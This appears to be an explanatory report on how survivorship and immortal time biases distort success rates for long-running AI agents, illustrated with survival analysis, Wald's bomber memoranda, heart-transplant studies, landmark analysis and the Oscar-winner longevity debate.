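# Survivorship and immortal time biases in evaluating long-horizon AI agents

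## How long agent runs are scored and how they end

Survivorship bias is the error of analysing only the units that lasted to some point as if they represented everything that started. Immortal time bias is the error of crediting a group with follow-up time in which its members could not have had the outcome, because they had to get through that time without it to join the group. Medical statisticians have worked on both problems for decades, and both now matter for AI agents, which are language models that work on a task by themselves, calling tools and reacting to the results, sometimes for hours. Some attempts crash, run out of time or end when a person steps in, and an estimate of an agent's ability or safety based only on the remaining attempts can be too high or too low.

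### Runs, harnesses and budgets

A run, also called a trial or an episode, is one attempt by an agent at one task, from launch until it ends for any reason. The harness is the software that gives the model its tools, limits and environment during the run. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the agent harness, which turns a model into an agent by handling its tool calls, from the evaluation harness, which launches, records and grades runs. This report uses "harness" for both because a fault in either can end a run.

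The budget is the limit on steps, tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) or clock time after which the harness ends the run. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lets an evaluator cap clock time, working time, messages, turns, tokens or money, according to UK AISI's *Setting Limits*. Working time is clock time minus time spent waiting, for example for an overloaded model provider or a person's approval. The type of limit partly determines which runs reach it. When the provider is busy, a run can reach its clock-time limit while waiting in a queue, even if it has done no more work than another run that finished.

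Single-question tests leave little room for these problems, because a model gives one response to one prompt and a grader marks it. Agent runs can be much longer. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li et al., 2026), runs on 46 command-line tasks averaged 239 turns, 9.8 million tokens and 89 minutes. Suppose the test setup has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing at each turn, and a run goes missing if it fails. A single question would then go missing 0.1% of the time, while a 239-turn run would go missing with probability 1 − 0.999²³⁹, or about 21%. Longer tasks lose a larger share of their runs and also tend to be harder, so the remaining runs are not a fair sample of those that started.

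Lost runs are also expensive to replace. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents between two and ten hours per software task and reports that a single long run can cost hundreds of dollars. It made five attempts per task with each combination of model and harness, so losing one run removes a fifth of the data for that task and combination.

### How a run leaves the data

Some runs never start, or end at once because the agent cannot reach its model. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) first tested several models through free accounts with daily quotas. The quotas ran out after the short tasks and before the long ones, which inflated the models' apparent success rate by up to 15%. The harness ended a run as soon as it hit an exhausted quota, and the study excluded 46 such runs from its results. Readers can't detect this kind of gap from a success rate alone, so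 they have to compare scored runs with planned runs at each task length.

Other runs start but then hit an infrastructure failure, which the evaluator attributes to the test setup and not to the agent. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), a study of the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, sets aside roughly 27% of trials for such failures, listing runner failures, provider interruptions, authentication errors, sandbox crashes and setup timeouts. Evaluators have to judge whether the setup or the agent caused a failure. An agent that crashes its container by filling the memory is arguably at fault, but the log may look the same as one from a faulty machine.

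A run can also reach its budget. Inspect then ends it without recording an error and scores whatever the agent has left behind, nearly always as incorrect. Terminal-Bench also grades the leftover state, and a minority of timed-out runs pass. Runs in long tests often end this way. In the study by Li and colleagues, 79% of the runs that failed their task were still in progress when time ran out.

Monitors and people also stop runs. A monitor may be a safety system that halts an agent before a dangerous command, or a much cruder check. Khanal and colleagues' harness aborted any run that repeated the same tool call with the same arguments three times within six steps. Human operators intervene when a run hangs. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* describes tests in which a few runs hang, someone kills the process, and the same runs hang again on retry. The operator can end this loop by recording the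 hung runs as terminated, so that the log counts as complete and automatic retries skip them.

Desai and colleagues found that some agents gave up, either by declaring a task infeasible or by quitting early. When an agent gives up by refusing, Inspect by default scores whatever it produced, but a setting treats the refusal as an error instead, which normally excludes the run from the success rate. NVIDIA's evaluation software gives refusals their own category, alongside those for infrastructure errors, timeouts and rate limits.

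Finally, the agent may finish, meaning that it hands in its work as done, though it may be wrong about that. Li and colleagues counted 14 runs in which the agent had earned at least three quarters of the available credit and stopped short of a solution. Seven different models did so on the same task, each with about 20 minutes left. Even when an ending looks correct, the score may depend on when the result is checked. Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, replayed fixed agent actions against a service that carried out a requested change only after a delay. All 150 delayed changes counted as failures when they scored at the moment the run stopped, but as successes when they waited for the service to settle.

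### One log and three success rates

Suppose an evaluator launches 100 runs of one agent with a four-hour limit. Twenty crash because of infrastructure failures, 30 reach the limit before finishing the task, and 50 finish, of which 40 succeed.

Forty successes in 100 launched runs is a success rate of 40%. This is the relevant figure for a customer who will use the agent on the same infrastructure, where crashes will affect them too. It measures the whole system, so a better hosting provider could raise it without any change to the model.

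Excluding the 20 crashes, the rate is 40 in 80, or 50%. This estimates how often the agent solves the task within four hours on working infrastructure, which many benchmarks aim to measure. *Beyond Memory* (2026) counts a run that exhausts its budget as a failure but retries runs that fail because of infrastructure. *γ-Scape* (2026), a test of embodied agents in simulation, replaces runs spoiled by faults until each system has three valid results on each task.

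But the 50% is right only if the crashed runs would have succeeded as often as the others, and there is reason to doubt that for long runs. Suppose 50 of the 100 launches were short tasks and 50 were long. Five short runs crashed, and 30 of the other 45 succeeded. Fifteen long runs crashed, and 10 of the other 35 succeeded. These totals match the log. If nothing had crashed and the agent had kept the same success rate on each kind of task, it would have solved about 48 of the 100. The gap is small in this example, but it grows as crashes concentrate on the tasks the agent finds hardest, and it changes sign if they concentrate on the easy ones.

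Among finished runs alone, the success rate is 40 in 50, or 80%. This rate is useful to someone deciding whether to trust a finished piece of work. It is a badly misleading measure of what the agent can do, because an agent that finished only trivial tasks and let time run out on all the others would score close to 100%.

The harness's default settings may determine which runs count toward the score before anyone has thought about it. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four runs: one correct, one incorrect, one that ends in an error, and one for which the grader gives no readable verdict. Inspect reports an accuracy of 1/2, leaving out the last two. If the option to score errored runs is switched on and the errored run's partial work is judged incorrect, the accuracy for the same four runs is 1/3.

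In statistics, an estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate, including which runs it covers and under which conditions. A bare "success rate" leaves these details out. One estimand is "the share of launched runs that solve the task within four hours, counting crashes as failures". Evaluators also need to specify whether a budget is part of the task or only limits how long they observe the run. Casheekar and Tangirala point out that a claim of success within 30 actions makes the limit part of the task, whereas an evaluator who only watches for 30 actions learns little about what the work already under way leads to later. Published time horizons (the human task length at which an agent's fitted success rate is 50%) also depend on such choices.

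Whichever of the three denominators is used, a failed run may reveal little about the skill under test, because the agent may never have reached a state where it could use that skill. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of security agents, examines whether runs reached that state. If an agent spends four hours failing to install a tool, the failure is real but is poor evidence about the agent's skill at finding software flaws.

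### The vocabulary of survival analysis

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event. Its vocabulary comes largely from medicine and fits agent runs well once each run has a time zero, the moment from which the evaluator follows and counts it. Here, time zero is the launch. The table shows the same 100 runs over their four hours.

| Hour | Running at the start | Crash | Finish | Hazard of a crash | Share still running at the end |
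|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 10% | 80% |
| 2 | 80 | 6 | 14 | 7.5% | 60% |
| 3 | 60 | 3 | 12 | 5% | 45% |
| 4 | 45 | 1 | 14 | 2.2% | 30% |

The set still at risk consists of the units under observation that could still have the event. The hazard is the chance that the event happens in the next short interval, given that it has not happened yet. At the start of the third hour, 60 runs are still at risk, and three of them crash during that hour, so the hazard of a crash is 5%. Dividing the three crashes by all 100 launches would give 3%, which is not the hazard, because 40 of those runs were no longer at risk.

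The survival function, S(t), is the probability of getting from time zero to time t without the event. If the event is any ending at all, S(2 hours) is 60%. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, an introduction written for cancer researchers, show how to build it up from one event time to the next:

S(tⱼ) = S(tⱼ₋₁) × (1 − dⱼ/nⱼ)

Here nⱼ is the number of runs at risk just before time tⱼ, and dⱼ is the number of events at that time. If each hour in the log is one step, the product is 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.667, or 30%, which is the share of runs still going at the limit.

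Censoring happens when observation ends before the outcome is known. When measuring how long the agent needs to finish, the 30 runs that reached the limit are censored, because we know only that each needs more than four hours. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies censoring to the step at which an agent first makes a claim that ends its run. The test stops at step 20, so an agent that has made no claim by then is censored at that step.

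Standard methods assume that censoring carries no information about what would have happened next. Clark and colleagues write that those who leave should be "as likely to have a subsequent event" as those who remain. A four-hour limit on every run of the same task meets this condition. An operator who kills runs that look stuck violates it, and statisticians call this informative censoring. A benchmark that sets longer limits for harder tasks and then pools the tasks may also violate it, though less obviously, because when observation ends depends on how hard the task was.

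A competing event is an ending that prevents the outcome of interest. For example, if a monitor halts a run before the agent breaks a safety rule, the agent can no longer break one in that run. Drug trials have a close parallel when patients stop treatment early. *Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)*, a study of how these trials estimate side effects, treats stopping early as a competing event when it also ends the recording of side effects.

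Competing events are easy to confuse with censoring, and in the log this mistake inflates the estimated crash risk. Finishing competes with crashing, because a finished run cannot crash. An analyst who treats the finished runs as censored multiplies the hourly chances of avoiding a crash, 0.90 × 0.925 × 0.95 × 0.978, and concludes that about 23% of runs crash within four hours, when only 20 of the 100 did. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* explains that this method overestimates the probability of the event of interest because it implicitly assumes that units with a competing event remain at risk. The 23% can be read as the share of runs that would crash if every agent had to keep working for the full four hours, but only if the finished runs would have gone on to crash as often as the unfinished ones did.

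Left truncation means that units that ended before observation began are missing from the data. For example, a company that starts logging its agents in June has no record of the ones it shut down in May. Truncation is harder to notice than censoring, because a censored run still appears in the data with a partial time.

### Survivorship bias and immortal time

Survivorship bias concerns which runs are in the sample. Reporting the 80% as the agent's ability is survivorship bias because it leaves out half of the launched runs. In safety work, the bias can understate or overstate the danger. If an evaluator keeps only finished runs, the sample excludes those that a monitor halted for dangerous behaviour, and the agent looks safer than it is. If the evaluator keeps only runs that lasted beyond three hours, the share with a violation may overstate the danger of an ordinary run, because longer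 runs have more time in which to misbehave.

Immortal time bias comes from how an analyst assigns time and groups within the sample, and it can distort results even when no runs are missing. In the same log, 60 runs are still going at the two-hour mark, and the harness picks 30 of them at random for a review in which the agent rereads its notes. Suppose the review has no effect on crashes. Four runs crash after the two-hour mark, two with a review and two without.

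Now the analyst compares the reviewed runs with all the others. Two of the 30 reviewed runs crashed, or 7%. Of the other 70, 18 crashed, or 26%, because this group includes all 16 crashes from the first two hours. A useless review therefore appears to prevent nearly three quarters of crashes. The reviewed runs include 60 run-hours of immortal time, two hours per run, in which none of them could have crashed, because a run that crashed in that time never got its review.

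The mistake is grouping runs at launch by something that happened to them two hours later. Checking for missing logs would not reveal it, because the comparison includes all 100 runs.

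## Wartime aircraft, heart transplants and the landmark method, 1943 to 1983

Around 1943 Abraham Wald, a mathematician in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, worked on an extreme case of survivorship bias in which he had damage records only for the bombers that returned. Immortal time became a subject of dispute about three decades later, when surgeons wanted to know whether heart transplants kept people alive.

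### Wald and the returning aircraft

Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, found very little evidence for the popular scene in which officers want to put armour where returning planes have the most bullet holes and Wald tells them to put it where there are none. W. Allen Wallis, a member of the group, later wrote that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits, and that Wald reasoned the other way. But Wald's memoranda are dry papers on probability. The Center for Naval Analyses published them only in 1980, though analysts had already used the method on data from Korea and Vietnam, according to the covering memo to the reprint. Marc Mangel and Francisco Samaniego's 1984 guide to the memoranda, which Casselman follows, is also about an estimation problem.

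*A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980) estimates the chance that a plane survives a hit. It uses the number of planes that went into combat, the number that returned, and the number of hits on each returning plane, but nobody could count the hits on the lost planes.

Wald's simplest derivation starts by imagining the same mission flown against dummy bullets, which mark a plane without harming it. Every plane returns, and some share bᵢ of them has exactly i hits. With real bullets, only a fraction Qᵢ of those planes gets home, where Qᵢ is the chance of surviving i hits. The share that actually returns with i hits is therefore aᵢ = bᵢ × Qᵢ, which means that bᵢ = aᵢ/Qᵢ. If only enemy fire brings planes down, every plane without a hit returns, and all the others took at least one hit. Adding up the others gives

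a₁/Q₁ + a₂/Q₂ + … + aₙ/Qₙ = 1 − a₀

Here n is the largest number of hits on any returning plane. Under Wald's assumptions no lost plane took more than that.

One equation can't determine several unknowns, so Wald began with the simplest case, in which each hit is equally dangerous however many the plane has already taken. Then Qᵢ = qⁱ, and the only unknown is q, the chance of surviving a single hit. In his first example, 400 planes attack and 20 are lost. Of the rest, 320 return without a hit, 32 with one, 20 with two, four with three, two with four and two with five. Inspecting only the returning planes would show 102 hits, none of them fatal. Solving the equation, which also accounts for the lost planes, gives q ≈ 0.85, so about 15% of hits are fatal. The solution also implies that about 12 planes fell to their first hit, five to their second and the other three to later hits.

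The estimate is possible because Wald knew how many planes had set out. It also depends heavily on the assumption of equal danger, and he wrote several memoranda on what happens without it. If damage accumulates, the equation gives only a range. In another invented data set, he let the chance of surviving the next hit shrink by between 10% and 20% each time. The chance of surviving one hit then lies between 84% and 97%, and the chance of surviving five between 9% and 15%. Small samples add further uncertainty. For 500 planes, again assuming equal danger, he calculated 95% confidence limits of 0.80 and 0.91 around an estimate of 0.85.

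The fifth of the eight memoranda covers the famous question of what bullet holes reveal about where a plane is vulnerable. Wald showed there that data from returning planes alone is not enough to answer it. If a plane has two areas and every hole on the returning planes is in the first, the enemy may never hit the second area, or every hit there may be fatal. The returning planes would look the same in both cases.

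To tell the two apart, an analyst has to know how hits spread over a plane before any planes are lost. Wald suggested working this out from the dispersion of the guns, or firing dummy bullets and recording where they land. In his worked example he assumed that hits fall in proportion to exposed area. The chance of surviving a hit on a given part is then

q(part) = q × (the part's share of hits on returning planes) / (the part's share of all hits)

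In this example, 359 of 400 planes return, and q is again 0.85. The engines make up 26.9% of the area but have 19.3% of the holes in the returning planes, so the probability of surviving a hit on an engine is 0.85 × 0.193/0.269, or 0.61. The fuselage has 34.6% of the area and 38.6% of the holes, which gives 0.95. So a hit on an engine brings the plane down 39% of the time and a hit on the fuselage 5% of the time, even though the returning planes have twice as many holes in the fuselage as in the engines.

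All these figures are hypothetical, and Casselman notes that Wald gave the military no advice. The closest he came was a remark in the last memorandum that such results could serve as "guides for locating protective armor". His point about identification also applies to a tally of the mistakes in an agent's finished runs, because a mistake missing from the tally may be rare or may be the kind that ends a run.

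### Heart transplants and the wait for a donor

Surgeons at Stanford began transplanting hearts in January 1968. Patients accepted as candidates had to wait for a donor, and some died waiting. Early reports on heart transplantation compared the survival of recipients with that of candidates who never received a heart, and the recipients did much better.

Mitchell Gail pointed out in 1972 that recipients had to survive until a donor was found. A candidate who died in the first week, before that happened, was counted as a non-recipient, while one who waited three months and died the day after surgery added three months of survival to the recipients' record. The sickest candidates were also the most likely to die early, so they were overrepresented among non-recipients.

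Starting each recipient's clock on the day of surgery takes the waiting time out of the recipients' survival, but the groups are still not comparable. Recipients still had to live long enough to get a heart, and all the early deaths are still in the other group. Yang, Burgess and Schooling (2025) later put this point in causal terms in *Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs*.

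Mantel and Byar (1974), in *Evaluation of Response-Time Data Involving Transient States*, instead let patients change groups. Everyone enters the untreated group on the day of acceptance. A patient who receives a heart moves to the treated group on the day of surgery and stays there. At each death, the analyst lists everyone still at risk and each person's group on that day. If surgery makes no difference, the chance that the death falls in the treated group equals that group's share of the people at risk. The analyst adds up these shares to get the expected number of deaths among treated patients, then compares it with the actual number.

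A made-up case with six candidates shows how much this changes. Ann dies on day 10, Bob on day 20 and Eve on day 40, all still waiting for a heart. Carl receives one on day 5 and dies on day 30. Dora receives one on day 25 and dies on day 60. Finn receives one on day 50 and is alive when the study closes. The last two columns of the table give the expected deaths among recipients. The first of these columns counts anyone who ever gets a heart as a recipient from the start, and the second counts them only from the day of their transplant.

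| Day | Death | At risk | Will ever get a heart | Has a new heart that day | Expected, groups fixed in advance | Expected, Mantel-Byar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ann | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 20 | Bob | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 30 | Carl | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 40 | Eve | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 60 | Dora | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Total | 5 | | | | 3.52 | 2.20 |

With the groups fixed in advance, the recipients had 2 deaths against 3.52 expected, and the non-recipients had 3 against 1.48. Dividing the recipients' ratio of observed to expected deaths by the non-recipients' gives a relative risk of 0.28, as if surgery prevented nearly three quarters of deaths. With the Mantel-Byar count, the recipients had 2 deaths against 2.20 expected and the waiting patients had 3 against 2.80, a relative risk of 0.85. Five deaths are far too few to support either figure,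 but the two differ only because the methods classify the time before transplant differently. On day 10 the fixed groups treat Dora and Finn as recipients, when both are still waiting and could have died that day without ever getting a heart.

The method handles time correctly, but patients still aren't chosen for surgery at random. It assumes that, without the transplant, Dora's prospects on the day of her surgery would be the same as those of the patients still waiting. Surgery will still look too good if surgeons pick the healthier candidates, and too bad if they give hearts to those closest to death. An analyst can adjust for recorded differences such as age, but a surgeon's impression of a patient may not be in the records.

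### What the Stanford records supported

Corrected analyses of the Stanford patients did not confirm the large benefit. *Nonparametric Tests of Independence for Censored Data* (Brown, Hollander and Korwar, 1973) describes earlier work by Turnbull, Brown and Hu, who found too little evidence to conclude that transplantation at Stanford prolonged life. The 1973 paper also tests which patient characteristics, including age, sex and length of the wait, were associated with longer survival after the operation. Statisticians continued to study these records, including Crowley and Hu in 1977 and Aitkin, Laird and Francis in *A reanalysis of the Stanford heart transplant data* (1983).

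The data are now a standard teaching example. R Documentation's *Survival of patients on the waiting list* describes one version that gives each patient's waiting time and another that divides each patient's follow-up into intervals. The second has 172 rows, two for each transplant recipient (before and after surgery) and one for everyone else. This format lets regression software apply the Mantel-Byar idea.

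A Cox model, the usual regression for hazards, can then compare recipients with waiting patients while adjusting for age, earlier heart surgery and year of acceptance. One such fit, which allows the effect of a transplant to vary with year of acceptance, gives a hazard ratio of 0.54 for a patient accepted in October 1967, meaning that a recipient's hazard of death is about half that of a similar patient still waiting. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.19 to 1.52, so the data are compatible with both a very large benefit and considerable harm. The estimated ratio rises by about 22% for each later year of acceptance and reaches 1, meaning no benefit, after roughly three years.

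That is weak evidence in either direction, and it does not show that the early transplants were useless. The records included too few patients to settle the question. The original comparison had obscured this by counting the time recipients spent waiting for a transplant as part of the transplant group's survival.

### The landmark method

Cancer doctors had a similar problem with tumour response. They call a patient a responder if the tumour shrinks by a set amount during treatment, and it was common to compare the survival of responders with that of non-responders. But a tumour takes time to shrink and a doctor has to be able to measure it, so a patient who dies in the first month almost always counts as a non-responder. Anderson, Cain and Gelber described a simple remedy in 1983:

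1. Before looking at survival, fix a time after the start of treatment. This is the landmark.
2. Drop every patient who died or left the study before the landmark.
3. Classify the remaining patients by whether they have responded by the landmark, and keep them in that group whatever happens later.
4. Follow both groups from the landmark onward and compare their survival.

Everyone in both groups was alive at the landmark, so the responders no longer gain an advantage from having had to survive long enough to respond. Weymann, Krebs and Regier (2024), in *Addressing immortal time bias in precision medicine*, call the landmark method the leading approach to immortal time in oncology.

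Suppose 200 patients start chemotherapy, with scans at two and four months, and that responding to treatment has no effect on survival. Forty die before the first scan, which shows that 60 of the remaining 160 have responded. Over the next two months, a fifth of the responders and a fifth of the non-responders die. At the second scan, 40 of the 80 remaining non-responders have now responded. Half of the patients alive at that scan die before the end of the year.

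| Comparison | Responders alive at one year | Non-responders alive at one year | Early deaths left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ever responded against never responded | 44 of 100 (44%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 0 |
| Landmark at two months | 24 of 60 (40%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 40 |
| Landmark at four months | 44 of 88 (50%) | 20 of 40 (50%) | 72 |

The ordinary comparison makes response look as if it more than doubles the chance of living a year. Both landmarks correctly find no difference.

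One drawback of the landmark estimates is that they are conditional. The figures of 40% and 50% are correct, but they describe only patients who have already lived two and four months, respectively. Of all 200 patients, 64 (32%) were alive at one year, so a new patient who took the 50% as a forecast would greatly overestimate their chance of surviving that long.

*Does cardiac transplantation prolong life and improve its quality?* (Hunt, Rider and colleagues, 1976) reported on 109 heart transplant recipients at Stanford. Their survival rates were 52% at one year and 43% at two. Among the 69 who had lived more than three months, the rates were 80% and 66%. Most of the difference comes from leaving out people who died soon after surgery.

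Discarding early events can also hide a treatment's main harm. If an operation kills many patients in the first weeks and helps the rest, an analysis with a three-month landmark will show only the benefit. The groups may also differ at the landmark even if they were alike at the start. If the operation kills the frailest patients, the survivors will be hardier and will do better for reasons unrelated to their new hearts. Yang and colleagues describe this as trading confounding for selection bias, and note that the landmark result may still be unbiased when the treatment has no effect on survival.

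Ignoring later changes of group usually dilutes a real effect. If response instead halves the risk of death from then on in the same 200 patients, about 68% of those who have responded by the two-month landmark live to one year. Among the landmark non-responders the figure is 50%, because 40 of them respond at the second scan and benefit from it. Without those late responses it would have been 40%, so they shrink the gap between the groups from 28 percentage points to 18. The Mantel-Byar method would have moved the late responders to the responder group on the day they responded, and it would also have counted the deaths before the landmark. The landmark method's advantage is that it leaves two fixed groups, each with an ordinary survival curve that a doctor can read.

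Finally, the analyst has to choose the landmark time. If it is very early, few patients have responded yet, and most eventual responders are counted as non-responders. If it is late, many of the deaths have already happened and are left out of the analysis. Weymann and colleagues report that estimates of treatment effects are highly sensitive to this choice, and that few studies check how their results change with another landmark. They advise choosing a time known or observed to be clinically significant, such as the usual delay before treatment begins. An evaluator setting a landmark for agent runs would have no such clinical times to use. Fixing the landmark in advance at least stops an analyst from trying several and publishing the one that shows the largest difference between groups.

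## Immortal time and its corrections in medicine, 2003 to 2026

Researchers kept making the transplant mistake, most often in drug studies, for decades after Mantel and Byar had shown how to avoid it. *Do Oscar Winners Live Longer than Less Successful Peers?* (Sylvestre, Huszti and Hanley, 2006) traces the explanation back to 1843, when William Farr pointed out that bishops outlive curates and generals outlive lieutenants because those who die young never reach the higher rank. Later writers called the error "survival bias" or "survivor treatment selection bias". A. M. Walker called it immortal time bias in a 1991 textbook, and the epidemiologist Samy Suissa used that name in the title of a 2003 paper on inhaled steroids for chronic lung disease.

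### Measuring the bias in drug studies

Drug studies are prone to this error because patients rarely start a drug on the day they enter the data. Suissa returned to the effect of such delays in 2008, as did Lévesque and colleagues in 2010. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand*, a critique of several drug studies, describes one that followed 9,704 American women aged 65 or over for about six years. Women on hormone replacement therapy had a 31% lower death rate than the others, and long-term users a 45% lower one. But the researchers had updated their list of users at a clinic visit three and a half years after the women joined. Women who started the therapy shortly before that visit counted as users for the whole period, while women who died before the visit could not be added to the list. The result for long-term users is even less reliable, because a woman must survive ten years to take a drug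 for that long.

An example shows the size of the error. Suppose a drug has no effect on a death rate of 10 per 100 person-years (a person-year is one person followed for one year). Eventual users spend 100 person-years waiting for their first prescription and 200 taking the drug, and 20 of them die. People who never take the drug spend 300 person-years in the study, and 40 of them die, including everyone who died before they could fill a prescription.

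If the waiting time counts as untreated, the two death rates are 20/200 and 40/400, and their ratio is 1. If it counts as time on the drug, they are 20/300 and 40/300, and the drug seems to halve the death rate. In general, with T₁ person-years on the drug, T₀ among people who never take it and I of waiting,

biased ratio = correct ratio × T₁/(T₁ + I) × T₀/(T₀ + I)

Both fractions are below 1, so the error always lowers the ratio. Leaving out the waiting time removes only the first fraction and gives 0.75 in the example, which is still wrong.

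Immortal time bias lowers the ratio, which makes a drug look good when the outcome is death. When the outcome is welcome, such as going home from hospital, the same bias makes a treatment look worse, as Martinuka, Hazard and colleagues (2024) note in *Methodological biases in observational hospital studies of COVID-19 treatment effectiveness*. The bias can also make a toxic chemical look safe. Workers with more than 15 years of exposure to vinyl chloride once seemed to have lower death rates than those with less, because the analysts had grouped them by their total exposure at the end of the study.

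In 2005, Zhou and colleagues measured how a drug's estimated benefit changes with the way analysts handle the delay before treatment. Using records of elderly patients in Quebec who had survived a heart attack, they compared those who started a statin within 90 days of leaving hospital with those who did not. Counting the users as treated from discharge gave a 38% reduction in further heart attacks and deaths. Starting follow-up at the first prescription for users, and on a random day within the 90 for everyone else, gave 10%. The two methods that handled the delay best, one of them a time-dependent analysis, gave about 20%, so the 10% estimate was an overcorrection.

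In a 2004 survey, van Walraven and colleagues found 52 published survival analyses that were open to the bias. In 35 of them it affected a result highlighted in the abstract, and correcting it could have changed the conclusion in more than half. They also examined a paper about Oscar winners and judged that it was not open to the bias.

### Do Oscar winners live longer?

In 2001 Donald Redelmeier and Sheldon Singh of the University of Toronto reported that actors and actresses who had won an Academy Award lived 3.9 years longer than performers who had never been nominated (79.7 years against 75.8). They studied 235 winners, 527 nominees who never won, and 887 controls of the same sex and similar age who had appeared in a film with a nominee. The winners' death rate was 28% lower. They remarked that the gain was about equal to that from curing all cancers.

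Their main analysis treated winners as winners from birth. But two winners had to live past 79 to win, and by age 65, 145 of the non-winners had died while 15 of the winners had yet to win. Sylvestre and colleagues reanalyzed a slightly updated version of the data, counting each winner as a non-winner until the day of the win and adjusting for sex and year of birth.

| Comparison | Lower death rate, winners from the start | Lower death rate, winners only after the win | Extra years, winners from the start | Extra years, winners only after the win |
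|---|---|---|---|---|
| With nominees | 23% (3 to 39) | 18% (−4 to 35) | 3.3 | 1.0 (−0.2 to 2.0) |
| With controls | 26% (8 to 40) | 15% (−5 to 32) | 3.7 | 0.7 (−0.3 to 1.6) |

The brackets hold 95% confidence intervals. After the correction, all of them include zero.

The reanalysis also assigned imaginary Oscars at random to performers who were still alive, to see how much advantage the error alone could create. Counting these performers as winners from the start made them appear to live 0.8 years longer than nominees and 1.7 years longer than controls.

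The drop from 3.7 years to 0.7 exaggerates the effect of the correction, however, because 3.7 years is a difference in whole lifespans, while 0.7 counts only the extra years lived between the win and 2001, when follow-up ended. The smaller figure therefore leaves out any later benefit to winners who were still alive. Death rates are a fairer comparison, and the estimated reduction in the death rate shrank by much less, from 26% to 15%. The corrected data are compatible with both no effect and a fairly large one.

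Redelmeier and Singh replied that the corrected model has a weakness. It assigns Jodie Foster, who first won at 25, and Judi Dench, who first won at 62, the same hazard from age 63 onward, although earlier wins were associated with longer lives in their data. When they applied the method to data updated to 2006, they found mortality reductions of 8% and 15%, depending on how they treated non-winners. Neither was statistically significant. Their 2001 paper had included one time-dependent estimate, a 20% reduction whose confidence interval just reached zero. The journal's editors wrote that they regretted not giving more emphasis to this "more equivocal but probably more correct result". Redelmeier and Singh (2022), in *Long-term mortality of academy award winning actors and actresses*, still reported a life expectancy 5.1 years longer for winners than for controls.

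### Misclassified time or misaligned starting points

Yang and colleagues argue that immortal time bias arises because people who survive until treatment differ from people who don't, and that counting time correctly does not make the two groups alike. Most accounts, including the arithmetic above, treat the bias as a classification error that analysts can fix by moving person-time to the correct group. Yang and colleagues use the question of whether a Nobel Prize lengthens life to distinguish two causal structures.

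Suppose an analyst follows scientists from the day they publish a discovery and classifies them as winners if they ever receive a prize for it. In a causal diagram, an arrow runs from "died early" to "never won", because the prize isn't given to the dead, and another runs from "died early" to "dead at the end of the study". Early death is then a common cause of the supposed exposure and the outcome, which is the definition of confounding. It makes winners look long-lived even if the prize has no effect on survival. Starting the winners' follow-up at the award doesn't remove this confounding, because both arrows remain.

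In the other structure, the analyst includes only scientists who lived to 75. If the prize affects survival, an arrow runs from "won early" to "alive at 75". Another arrow runs to "alive at 75" from an unmeasured cause such as poor health, which also has an arrow to later death. Restricting the study to these survivors creates an association between the prize and poor health, which statisticians call selection bias.

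A hypothetical example with 100 treated and 100 untreated patients, half of each group frail, illustrates the second bias. Without treatment, 60% of the frail patients and 20% of the others die in the first year. Treatment halves both risks that year and has no effect afterwards. At the start of the second year, 35 of the 80 treated survivors are frail, compared with 20 of the 60 untreated survivors. If the untreated risks stay the same in the second year, 38% of the treated survivors and 33% of the untreated survivors die. An analyst who included only patients alive at one year would conclude that a life-saving treatment was slightly harmful.

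The same records can produce either immortal time bias or selection bias. *Target Trial Emulation Potential and Pitfalls* (Hubbard, 2024) gives the example of a two-dose Covid-19 vaccine. If researchers follow people from the first dose but group them by whether they got the second, the second-dose group has immortal time. If they group people at the first dose but start following them at the second, the study includes only people who got both doses, which is selection bias.

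Treating immortal time bias as a bookkeeping error is correct but incomplete. In the drug example, moving 100 person-years to the right column gave exactly the right answer because starting the drug was unrelated to how ill patients were. When doctors choose whom to treat, as at Stanford, correcting the misplaced time is not enough, and the analyst also needs to account for how patients were selected.

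### The target trial

*Specifying a target trial prevents immortal time bias and other self-inflicted injuries* (Hernán, Sauer and colleagues, 2016) argues that these errors come from departing from the design of a randomised trial. In a trial, a patient meets the entry criteria, gets a treatment assignment and starts to be followed at the same moment, called time zero. Researchers can imitate this in an observational study if they first write down the trial they would have liked to run, called the target trial.

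*The Target Trial Framework for Causal Inference From Observational Data* (Hernán, Dahabreh and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as two steps, first writing the protocol for the target trial and then trying to imitate that trial with the available records. The protocol specifies who is eligible, which treatment strategies are compared, how patients are assigned to them, when follow-up starts and ends, what the outcome is, which effect is of interest and how to analyse the data.

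The 2016 paper uses the example of a trial of daily aspirin after colon cancer surgery. Patients enter one month after the operation, and the outcome is death within five years. The paper lists four ways an observational study that imitates such a trial can go wrong.

| Where time zero falls | What the analyst does | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| After eligibility and assignment | Deletes the first year of follow-up | Left truncation: early deaths are missing |
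| After assignment, with new entry criteria | Also requires patients to meet criteria at the later date | More selection, on things that aspirin may have changed |
| Before eligibility is complete | Groups patients by aspirin use before the month after surgery is over | Nobody in the study can die until that month is over |
| At eligibility, with assignment later | Counts patients as aspirin users if they go on to fill three prescriptions | Classical immortal time |

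In a real trial, a patient assigned to aspirin who died before filling three prescriptions would stay in the aspirin group.

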